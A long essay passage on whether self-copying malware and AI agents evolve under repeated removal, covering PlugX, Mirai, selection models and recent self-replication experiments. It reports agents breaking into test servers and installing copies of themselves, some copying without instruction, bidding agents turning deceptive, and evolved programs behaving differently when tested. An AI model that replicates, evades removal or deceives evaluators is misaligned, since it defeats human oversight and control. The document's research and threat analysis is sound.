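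This is a much bigger inherited change than a few garbled lines, since the hybrid has the abilities of both parents. Bitdefender's announcement, *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012), said that hybrids could spread more rapidly and estimated that there were about 260,000 of them worldwide. But the company had counted files in a collection, which is weak evidence of how many computers were infected, and it reported no measurements of how fast hybrids spread. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) pointed out that Bitdefender also seemed to have no evidence that a hybrid did more damage than a virus and a worm infecting the same computer separately.

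Many hybrids may have existed simply because the virus involved was common. Bitdefender's main example involved Virtob, also called Virut, which accounted for 8% of all malware detections three years earlier, according to Stewart (2009). A virus that common would infect many worms even if the combination benefited neither.

The evidence of an advantage is better for CIH, a virus that infected Windows 95. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a copy in which random corruption changed non-essential code. The altered virus could still replicate, and most scanners no longer recognised it. The same researchers also say that security products sometimes failed to recognise a worm after a virus had infected it, or after another product had removed the virus. In the last case, as with Dzt, an attempt to remove malware caused the change.

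These advantages were probably short-lived. The altered CIH no longer matched a particular pattern in scanners' databases, but antivirus companies could add a new pattern, and the virus had not become any better at evading that one.

### After the operators have gone

An abandoned worm is a simple test of whether malware changes without a programmer, because nobody is updating it. The best recent example is a version of PlugX, a spying tool that criminals and government hackers have used for more than 15 years. This version copies itself onto USB flash drives and infects the computers people plug them into. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop it.

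TechSpot dates the worm to 2019, although one of its files is dated July 2020. At some point the operators stopped using the server that controlled it. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the server's internet address, and infected computers began contacting their server instead. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it in six months, and 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a typical day.

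The number of infected machines is less certain, because one computer can appear under many addresses over time. Senki's undated *PlugX Infections* estimates only about 9,000, though some machines may have been cleaned before that count. In August 2024, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants to delete the worm, and by early January 2025 it had removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The worm had therefore lasted at least a year or so without its operators, and possibly much longer.

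There is no sign that the worm changed during this time. Aimé and Meslay found that a single clean-up command would work on every infected computer, which suggests that the part of the worm that receives commands was the same everywhere. This evidence is fairly weak, because they don't report comparing copies from different machines. Their server also ignored any request that wasn't in PlugX's usual format, so they would have missed a copy that had changed enough to send something different.

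The clean-up also exerted little selection on the worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that authorities in ten countries sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses. They mainly used a method that removed the worm from computers but left it on flash drives. A copy on a flash drive could survive, but every copy of this worm puts itself on drives, so the survivors had no inherited advantage over the deleted copies.

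Conficker also lasted for years without anyone maintaining it. Spafford predicted in 1994 that the several hundred well-established viruses would keep spreading for many years even if nobody wrote another. Software can persist for a long time just because nobody cleans old machines and disks.

### Mirai's descendants

Malware can also outlive its operators when other people take over its code. Mirai, a botnet of internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, became famous for attacks in the second half of 2016 that overwhelmed websites with traffic. Its source code leaked shortly afterwards. *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017) reports that the number of infected devices rose from 213,000 to 483,000 in two weeks around that time. Grooten (2018), in *VB2018 paper*, calls Mirai the clearest example of how a leak can produce many new families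 of malware.

The new botnets competed for many of the same devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Griffioen and Doerr, which found that the variants that held out against their rivals were distinctive. Some exploited flaws that the others didn't, some concentrated on one region, and some kept rivals out of the devices they had taken.

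Böck and colleagues then followed two of Mirai's most popular descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months. The two had diverged so far that only 0.8% of the addresses they infected overlapped. Hajime had 10 ways of getting into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. Both had replaced Mirai's central control with a peer-to-peer network.

Restarting a device was enough to remove the original Mirai, but many later variants, including Mozi, could survive a restart. Hajime, another branch of the family, also did well, even though it could not survive a restart and relied on infecting the device again. These differences arose because programmers started from the leaked code and added what they wanted, but someone who had only the infected devices to study might attribute them to evolution by natural selection.

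In *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware* (2020), Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues traced such relationships on a much larger scale. They collected more than 93,000 samples of malware for internet-connected devices over three and a half years and reconstructed family trees from similarities in the code. The trees are tangled because programmers borrow from several families at once. *Classification of cyber attacks on IoT and ubiquitous computing devices* (2023) reports, for example, that EnemyBot contains traces of both Mirai and Bashlite, an older botnet.

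A family tree like this shows which programs are related, but not who or what changed them. A copying error and a programmer's edit can both leave a descendant that closely resembles its parent. *MASCOT* (2025) notes that Cozzi's group later checked its findings against source code, which is better evidence of what programmers did. There is little doubt that programmers made the changes to Mirai, because its code was public and people were openly reworking it.

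Mirai's descendants therefore had inheritance, variation and competition, but people supplied the variation. Takedowns could still make sturdier designs more common without anyone planning it, if the botnets that survived were also the ones programmers copied most often. But a programmer would have to write each new design.

### Why random changes don't add up

The usual explanation for why malware hasn't evolved is that random changes to machine code nearly always break it. Machine code is the form of a program that a processor runs, and a virus written in it has few parts it can do without. Chess points out that such a virus must also copy itself almost perfectly to spread at all, so it produces few mutations.

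Iliopoulos and colleagues write that experiments with digital organisms, which are programs that researchers build to evolve, suggest that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations leave a program working. They put the figure for the machine code of ordinary PCs at only a fraction of a percent.

That difference grows quickly when a new ability takes several steps. Suppose a virus needs five changes in a row and must keep working after each one. If 25% of changes are harmless, five random changes will all be harmless about once in 1,000 tries. If only 0.5% are harmless, that will happen about once in 320 billion tries. Even then, the virus would only still work, and almost all of the survivors would have gained nothing useful.

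Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In a long-running laboratory experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that a computer virus could go through that many generations in a few weeks at most.

Macro viruses were less fragile, yet they don't seem to have evolved much either. Many of their mutations were harmless because they affected parts that did very little. About half of Npad's 100 lines rarely ran, which is why it could survive so much corruption. Most of its 70 variants probably differed in ways that didn't affect how they spread. Evolution needs changes that affect how well a program reproduces without breaking it.

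Iliopoulos and colleagues thought someone could design malware to get around the problem of fragile code. Even then, they considered it entirely possible that evolution would mostly produce harmless versions, as often happens with biological viruses.

### Would a language model remove the obstacle?

A language model can change a program without breaking it. It can rewrite a function, run the result and correct any mistakes, as current models routinely do for software developers. A capable model could probably keep far more than 40% of its altered versions working. In Hintze's experiment every altered copy of the program failed, but the model that wrote them was very small.

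An agent's instructions are even easier to change, because they are ordinary text. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, altered prompts had large effects on how well the agents did, but none stopped an agent from answering. Npad lacked this combination. However, separate software copied the agents in that experiment, so no change to a prompt could interfere with the copying. If an agent had to copy itself, a badly rewritten instruction might prevent it from doing so, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

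So language models seem to remove most of the problem of fragile code, but they don't guarantee useful variation. A program that used a model only to disguise its code, as some recent malware has tried to do, would still be polymorphic. Models also don't rewrite text at random, so they might remove the small differences that selection needs, or change every copy in the same direction whether or not that helped the copies survive.

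A version of Spafford's objection about size also applies to AI agents. The weights of a capable open-weight model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an operating system, and few of the machines in an ordinary botnet could run such a model. An agent that uses a model over the internet avoids this problem, but the company that runs the model can cut it off.

A language model could also count as a programmer. If an operator tells a model to make some malware harder to remove, the result is designed, even though no human wrote the code. But if an agent rewrote its notes during ordinary work, and one of the changes happened to make its copies harder to remove, that change would be as unplanned as the corruption in Npad. It would also be much more likely than that corruption to leave a working program that behaved differently. Past malware offers little guidance on how far such changes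 could go, because even metamorphic viruses, which rewrote all of their own code, kept doing the same thing.

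## What does repeated removal select for?

Repeated removal makes any inherited trait associated with surviving and leaving copies more common in a population. Resistance to removal is only one such trait. In experiments, programs have evolved to copy themselves more efficiently or to behave differently when tested. One population of AI agents lost most of its ability to do arithmetic because selection favoured short answers.

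### Five rounds of removal

In an illustrative example, a million copies of a program are running, and defenders remove most of them in each of five rounds. Half of the copies each have a 10% chance of surviving a round. The other half have an inherited difference that raises the chance to 20%. The survivors make no new copies between rounds.

| After round | Ordinary copies | Hardier copies | Hardier share |
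|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 67% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 500 | 4,000 | 89% |
| 4 | 50 | 800 | 94% |
| 5 | 5 | 160 | 97% |

About 165 copies remain, and 160 of them are the hardier kind. The average chance of surviving a round has risen from 0.15 to almost 0.20, although no individual copy has changed. The average can't rise above the hardier copies' original chance of surviving, however long the removal goes on. Four more rounds would probably eliminate the program.

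Removal by itself only makes some existing variants more common. For evolution to go further, the survivors have to multiply, and some of the new copies have to differ in ways that help them survive. Suppose the 165 survivors grow back to a million, and one new copy in 100,000 has a further change that raises its chance of surviving to 0.4. About ten copies would have the change. Their ratio to the others would double with each round of removal and regrowth, so they would become the majority after about 17 rounds.

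Most botnets in the historical record faced only one or two large takedowns, but owners clean and replace machines all the time, and security software deletes files every day. If removal does shape a lineage of self-copying agents, this routine removal may have a larger effect than the large takedowns because it happens far more often.

### Selection and rewriting

George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some members leaving more copies than others. The other comes from copies differing from their originals:

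Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, which in the example is 1 for a hardier copy and 0 for an ordinary one, so its average, z̄, is the share of copies that are hardier. w is the number of copies each original has at the next count, including the original itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when originals with the trait leave more copies than those without it. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between an original and its copies, and E is the average over all the originals.

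In the first round, w averages 0.1 for ordinary copies and 0.2 for hardier ones, so w̄ is 0.15. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

Cov(w, z) = 0.10 − (0.15 × 0.50) = 0.025

Dividing by 0.15 gives the selection term, 0.167. The transmission term is zero because every survivor is unchanged, so the hardier share rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Regrowth wouldn't alter this result if every survivor made the same number of copies, because w and w̄ would increase by the same factor.

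When an operator rewrites the software, the change belongs in the transmission term. Suppose that after the first round an operator updates half of the surviving ordinary copies to give them the hardier trait. This adds another 0.167 to the hardier share, bringing it to 0.83. Someone who knew only the shares before and after could not tell that selection had produced half of the change and the operator the other half. The changes that GameOver Zeus's operators made to their code belong almost entirely in the transmission term, even though removal attempts prompted them.

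An AI agent that revises its own instructions or notes before copying itself would also contribute to the transmission term. Faulty copying would too, and it usually works against selection. If one in ten of the surviving hardier copies lost the trait, the trait's share after the first round would be 0.60 instead of 0.67. A rare trait that doubles survival can't spread if more than half of its carriers' copies lose it.

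The covariance does not depend on why the carriers of a trait survived. If hardier copies also had longer instruction files, long files would become more common even if length did not affect survival. This effect mattered a great deal in one of the experiments on AI agents.

### Variants from a dying lineage

A lineage whose reproduction number, R, stays below 1 may still make many copies before it dies out, and one of those copies could be a variant that spreads better.

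Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, studied this risk for diseases that jump from animals to people. The first case infects R others on average, each of those infects R more, and so on. The expected total is therefore:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives two cases on average, 0.9 gives ten, and 0.99 gives 100. Antia and colleagues found that a rise in R can markedly increase the chance of an epidemic even when R stays below 1, because longer chains of infection give the pathogen more opportunities to mutate.

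The same reasoning works for software. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 is a variant with an R of 2. Even this variant could die out by bad luck while it has only a few copies. In the model used in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009), a variant that starts from a single copy dies out half the time. An ancestor with an R of 0.5 produces one new copy on average before its line dies out, so its chance of starting a variant line that lasts is about 1 in 2,000. The line of an ancestor with an R of 0.9 also dies out, but it produces nine new copies on average first, which makes the chance nine times as high, or about 1 in 220.

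Repeated introductions add to the risk. For AI agents, an introduction would occur each time someone releases a self-copying agent or loses control of one. If each introduction has a 1 in 220 chance of leading to a lasting line, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 36%. With a 1 in 2,000 chance for each, it is 5%. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to the epidemiology software superspreading, applies Antia and colleagues' model to several introductions at once and shows that each one adds less to the risk than the one before.

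It is hard to predict when a lasting line will appear. According to *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* (2010), the number of introductions before a disease takes hold has a standard deviation about as large as its average. If each release has a 1 in 220 chance of starting a lasting line, there is a 20% chance that one will appear within the first 50 releases and a 10% chance that it will take more than 500.

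A variant may also need several changes before it can spread by itself. Antia and colleagues considered a case in which the intermediate variants spread no better than the ancestor, and each extra change required made an epidemic less likely. In one of Arinaminpathy and McLean's simulations, partial adaptations brought almost no benefit, and the virus entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off. Only 0.16% of the outbreaks before then involved more than two people, so there was very little warning. When partial adaptations could raise R to 0.9, larger outbreaks tended to come before the virus took off.

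A long run of failures is therefore only limited reassurance. If each introduction had a 0.7% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing 100 failures in a row.

Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, found that more mutation usually raises the risk of emergence, except in some cases where harmful mutations are possible. *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* (2018) reports that a pathogen is most likely to evolve its way into a population when an intermediate proportion of hosts are resistant. If few are resistant, a variant that can infect resistant hosts gains little, and if nearly all are, the original pathogen makes too few copies to produce that variant. Similarly, a takedown that removes a moderate share of copies could give resistant variants an advantage while leaving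 a large enough population to produce them.

These are models of disease, and they assume that a variant with an R above 1 can arise. Nobody knows whether one could arise from any AI agent or, if so, how often copying would produce it.

### Evolution among simple programs

Experiments with digital organisms show what can happen when a population of self-copying programs keeps varying and losing members. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence of what evolution can do but not of what it usually does.

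Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1990, is one of the earliest examples. Programs in Tierra copied themselves with occasional errors, and the system deleted the oldest programs and those that generated the most errors. An ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and became parasites that used their neighbours' code. Other programs became immune, some parasites got around that immunity, and hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites.

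Tierra constantly deleted programs, but its parasites succeeded because they were shorter than other programs and took less computation to copy, not because they were hard to delete. The selection term in Price's equation depends on how many copies a program leaves, so a variant that makes twice as many copies between removals gains as much as one that survives removal twice as often. If takedowns affect how AI agents evolve at all, they might produce agents that spread faster but are no harder to remove.

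An experiment in Avida, a later system of the same kind, is closer to a takedown because the removal targeted a particular behaviour. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates while preventing them from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then started to rise. Fast replicators were passing the test because the organisms had come to behave differently in it than in the main population.

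Ofria changed the test to resemble the main population more closely. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates within the population and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

These organisms couldn't plan and had no representation of Ofria or his purpose, yet selective removal was enough to produce something that looked like deception. It wasn't a drive to persist, because each organism only had a response that had worked for its ancestors. Conditions were also unusually good for this result, because Ofria applied the same test to every mutant in a system built for evolution. Defenders who use one fixed test for a long time may create some of the same conditions.

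Digital evolution can also produce abilities that take many steps to evolve. In another Avida experiment, by Richard Lenski and colleagues, about half of the populations evolved a complex logical function. The versions that evolved used between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful, and two cut an organism's fitness in half. So a lineage doesn't have to improve at every step, as long as it can survive the setbacks.

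### When selection stops evolution

Selection can also remove the variation that evolution needs. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which organisms could evolve their own mutation rates. The researchers expected this to improve the results, but the organisms evolved to stop mutating. Most mutations are harmful, so a parent that copies itself exactly will usually leave more working offspring than one that doesn't, even though its descendants lose the ability to adapt.

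Hintze found the same tendency in very small language models. In one population, selection raised the share of exact copies among offspring from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. In another experiment, 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate stopped mutating completely, and most of the others died out.

Selecting for the wrong trait can end a population. When Hintze selected models only for how quickly they replicated, a fast variant took over, but its offspring could not replicate. The population died out one generation later.

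Traits that don't affect copying tend to decay. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts to carry but did not select for keeping them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. An AI agent's original task might fade similarly if doing it didn't affect whether the agent's copies survived. Over many generations, the instructions that affected survival would then make up a larger share of what the agent inherited, even if no one added to them.

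### A market for arithmetic

The simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues is the clearest demonstration so far of selection among AI agents. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of the 25 rounds, they all received the same five-digit multiplication problem.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost them 500. In the token market, agents paid one unit for every token they wrote and nothing for wrong answers. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

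At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets. In the accuracy market, 37% of answers were correct, and the average agent lost about 215 units a round. In the token market, the average agent wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units.

The neutral control had no payments and lost two random agents each round. Each condition had ten runs, and the table shows the averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of largest lineage |
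|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The agents in the token market became very bad at arithmetic, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the market selected for short answers, and language models are generally less accurate when they don't write out their working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were strongly correlated (0.82).

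Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. In Price's equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with success in the token market, even though accuracy itself did not affect an agent's balance. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral control as in the two markets, so it came from the model, not from selection.

The change is visible in the prompts. Late in the accuracy market, they included advice such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". The model that rewrote the prompts had no more information about the payment rules than the agents did.

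If the neutral control's 29-point rise in accuracy was more than chance, it came from the rewriting and belongs in the transmission term. Rewriting could then account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, and selection in the token market would have had to overcome its effect. This division is rough because rewriting may affect different prompts differently. By comparing the markets with the control, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, but not the increase in token use in the accuracy market.

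Family trees provide separate evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent alive at the end descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral control. When one lineage takes over, everything else in its founder's prompt can spread with it. Investigators could look for the same pattern among agents in the field, but only if they had enough samples to reconstruct the tree.

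Bankruptcy removed agents in this experiment much as a takedown might, so a takedown could also change traits that defenders hadn't considered. The specific correlation between accuracy and token use is less informative because it depends on the task and the model. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already expected the two to be linked, used only one model, and adjusted some settings in a pilot study. Nobody has measured which traits would correlate with surviving a takedown.

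A trait can also survive selection against it if it is linked to a useful one. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that produced a substance that benefited their neighbours. When researchers increased the fitness penalty for producing it, most populations soon lost the genes responsible. A few populations consistently kept them, because those genes overlapped with others that the organisms needed to live. Similarly, defenders might find it hard to select against a behaviour in an agent if the instruction that causes it also makes the agent useful to its operator.

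### Other experiments with agents

The same selection can have different effects on different models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving resources to one another. The most successful half survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those using GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those using Gemini 1.5. The study had no neutral control, so some of these changes may have come from how each model rewrote strategies. Either way, the result suggests that experiments on one model can't show how another would respond to takedowns.

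Some of the more worrying results come from experiments that people describe as evolution but did not select among copies. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents became deceptive about their abilities and won more contracts. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased as well. Pilgrim and colleagues, who summarise both studies, point out that the bidding agents changed individually, without selection in a population. In Price's terms, an agent's rewriting of itself contributes to transmission, and it can change a population much faster than removal can.

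The experiment in *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to selecting for resource acquisition. The researchers ran a small open-weight model in a sealed set of simulated computers and repeatedly trained it on the attempts in which it had gained storage space. In the first of three lineages, the average space gained per run rose from 3.7 gigabytes to 17 after one round of training. It reached about 29 gigabytes in the seventh version, then fell to 24 by the thirteenth.

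The model's instructions told it to find and free up space for future backups, so it already had the goal of getting space. Dodgson and colleagues nonetheless describe the model as learning through survival, without an objective set from outside. The experiment shows that selection can make a model better at getting resources it has been told to get, but it is not evidence that selection would create the goal.

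### Laboratories and the open internet

Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024, tried to let agents evolve on the open internet. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on social media and used the proceeds to pay for computing. An agent could reproduce if its token reached a total value of $500,000. If it failed to do so within a set period, it had to shut itself down. Offspring received an altered copy of their parent's settings.

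In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for several months. The original agent had two offspring, which had six between them. Those six had four, the four had one, and that one had none. The average number of offspring per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and zero. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running.

Much of what determined success was unrelated to the agents' inherited settings. The first two offspring benefited from a wave of speculation in new tokens. Trading bots then bought up tokens as soon as they appeared and wiped out one generation of launches. Hu and Rong compare this to predators and prey evolving in response to each other, but the project's developers wrote the defences, so it is another case of rewriting by operators.

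Memory caused further changes. Some internet users repeated insults to the agents until the agents started using them. The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, had identical code but gave opposite answers when a developer asked about letting people help design the agents' descendants. Hu and Rong plausibly attribute this to two weeks of different experiences, but language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, and one pair of agents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

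Laboratory experiments leave out most of this. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents never had to find or pay for a machine, they didn't compete directly, and nobody tampered with their prompts. The Spore.fun agents depended on a social media platform that limited how much they could post, and their developers could stop any of them with a switch.

The internet also changes in ways that a simulation doesn't. Hu and Rong note that Tierra and Avida produced a burst of novelty and then levelled off because their organisms had exhausted what a fairly simple environment offered. On the internet, changing markets, new software and hostile strangers could keep creating new pressures, but they could also change too quickly for any trait to stay useful long enough to spread.

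Researchers have a way to identify the cause of a change in a laboratory, but not on the internet. Pilgrim and colleagues could repeat a run ten times, read every prompt, trace every agent's ancestry and compare the results with a neutral control. Spore.fun ran only once, without a control, and its developers intervened throughout. If its agents had become harder to shut down, Hu and Rong would have found it very hard to show that selection was responsible.

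None of the experiments on language-model agents involved defenders who looked for copies, removed the ones they found and changed their methods when some escaped. Ofria did something similar in Avida, but his organisms were far simpler than an AI agent and could adapt to a new test only by mutating further.

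## Can today's AI agents copy themselves from machine to machine?

In experiments, AI agents have broken into prepared computers and installed working copies of themselves, and some of those copies have done the same. But in the main studies, researchers told the agents to spread, and the targets were easier to break into than most real machines. The studies also differ in how much of the work the agent had to do, so their success rates are hard to compare.

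### Testing the parts separately

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wants to detect this ability early because the consequences of replication could be especially hard to reverse. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the institute divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks covering these parts and tested five leading models on them. The models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly, but the team concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

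A model can do well on tests of separate replication skills and still fail to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks, but that score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeded in only 7% of attempts would score 52% by that measure. Replication also requires every step to work in the same run. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

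### Copying to an open machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. They put 32 open-weight models into the same scaffold and told each one to replicate itself, without explaining how. The target was on the same physical server, in a separate container, which is an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer. The agent already had access to the container, so it didn't have to break in. An attempt counted as a success only if both the copied model and its scaffold were running and responding to requests.

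Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. Larger models generally did better, with success rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters (another name for weights) to 70% at 123 billion. These percentages are rough, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* had already criticised statistical gaps in an earlier paper by the Fudan group, which reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models.

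OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own, generally more capable models could do only a few of the sub-tasks that replication requires. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' scaffolds were part of the reason, but the companies hadn't published enough detail to check. Pan and colleagues also saw some systems copy themselves without being told to, although that concerns agents' tendencies rather than their abilities.

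By early 2025, then, models able to run on a personal computer could install working copies of themselves on computers they had access to. A worm also has to get into computers whose owners haven't given it access.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added that step. Their prompt told the agent to break into a named server, obtain login details, and install a full copy of a model and its scaffold. The server ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a request.

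| Model | Which weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
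| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% came between Claude models released nine months apart, and it is far too large to be chance. The newer model was mostly better at moving a very large set of files and getting them running on an unfamiliar machine, rather than at breaking in. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy at the end of only two.

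However, the 81% isn't a rate of self-replication. Claude and GPT agents can't copy their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. The next generation would have been Qwen agents, which completed the same task only 19% of the time.

The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B did so in a third of its runs using a single GPU, the kind of processor that most AI models run on. In one demonstration, the researchers gave it a single prompt and left it alone. It spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different planted weakness in each. The four machines were on three continents. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

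Success was rarer in a larger set of chained tests using Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, then ran the copy against a new target. The copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the falling rates don't show that the copies were getting worse.

Even a 6% success rate could be enough for a population to grow, because R depends on how many copies an agent makes before its removal. An agent that succeeded 6% of the time would produce about one copy on average if it could attempt 17 targets, and more if it could attempt more. The number of suitable targets therefore matters as much as skill, but Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find any. They expect finding targets to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few internet servers have a suitable GPU, and the agent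 would need to find ones that it could also reach and break into.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring ability, but a refusal also ends a lineage. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step and 327 of 421 at the third. Its success rates over all runs at those steps were 7% and 1%. Refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the prompt described the task, so a difference in inherited instructions could change how often an agent reproduces.

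The copies also differed in small ways that no one planned. Agents chose their own method of moving the weights, and each one arranged and configured the new installation differently. Air and colleagues mention these differences because they make copies harder to detect, but did not measure whether any of them affected later copying.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easier than real ones. The targets had planted weaknesses, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and kept login details in places where real web applications rarely do. These differences are a good reason to doubt that a third of attempts would succeed against real servers, but they cast less doubt on the improvement between Claude models, because the older model could already break in.

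Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about agents spreading on their own. A criminal's worm would have an operator, so any improvement in it could be the operator's work.

### A worm among 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could choose among many targets. The researchers, mostly from the University of Toronto and the University of Cambridge, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. They designed a worm to take over as many machines as it could, released it from one of them, and let it run for seven days without human help. The worm used an unmodified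 open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

Across 15 runs, the worm correctly identified a weakness on an average of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4. Runs averaged about five generations of copies, and two reached seven.

Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mainly because the model wrote faulty code for a sound plan. But when one copy failed on a machine, another could try it later with a different approach, so the worm got much further than a single agent would have. It still spread slowly compared with ordinary worms such as WannaCry, which used a fixed method and encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

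A conventional worm stops spreading when its targets have patched the few flaws it can exploit. This one worked out an approach for each target. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The researchers' system gave the agent published information about those flaws, and the agent then took control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. Patching one flaw would therefore block one route into a machine without stopping the worm.

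Guan and colleagues made the worm's task easier in several ways. They planted at least one weakness in every machine and used no antivirus or other active defences. The model also struggled to install itself, so they built tools that handled much of the installation. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled, but this figure isn't comparable to Pan and colleagues' results, because their agents had to work out the installation themselves.

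The worm didn't fully support itself in the main runs either, because its copies all used models on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its own model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines stood in for computers with GPUs, and copies on the others were supposed to send their requests to those five. In a network like this one, cleaning a handful of machines could leave all the others without a model, even though the worm has no single point of failure, as Guan and colleagues emphasise.

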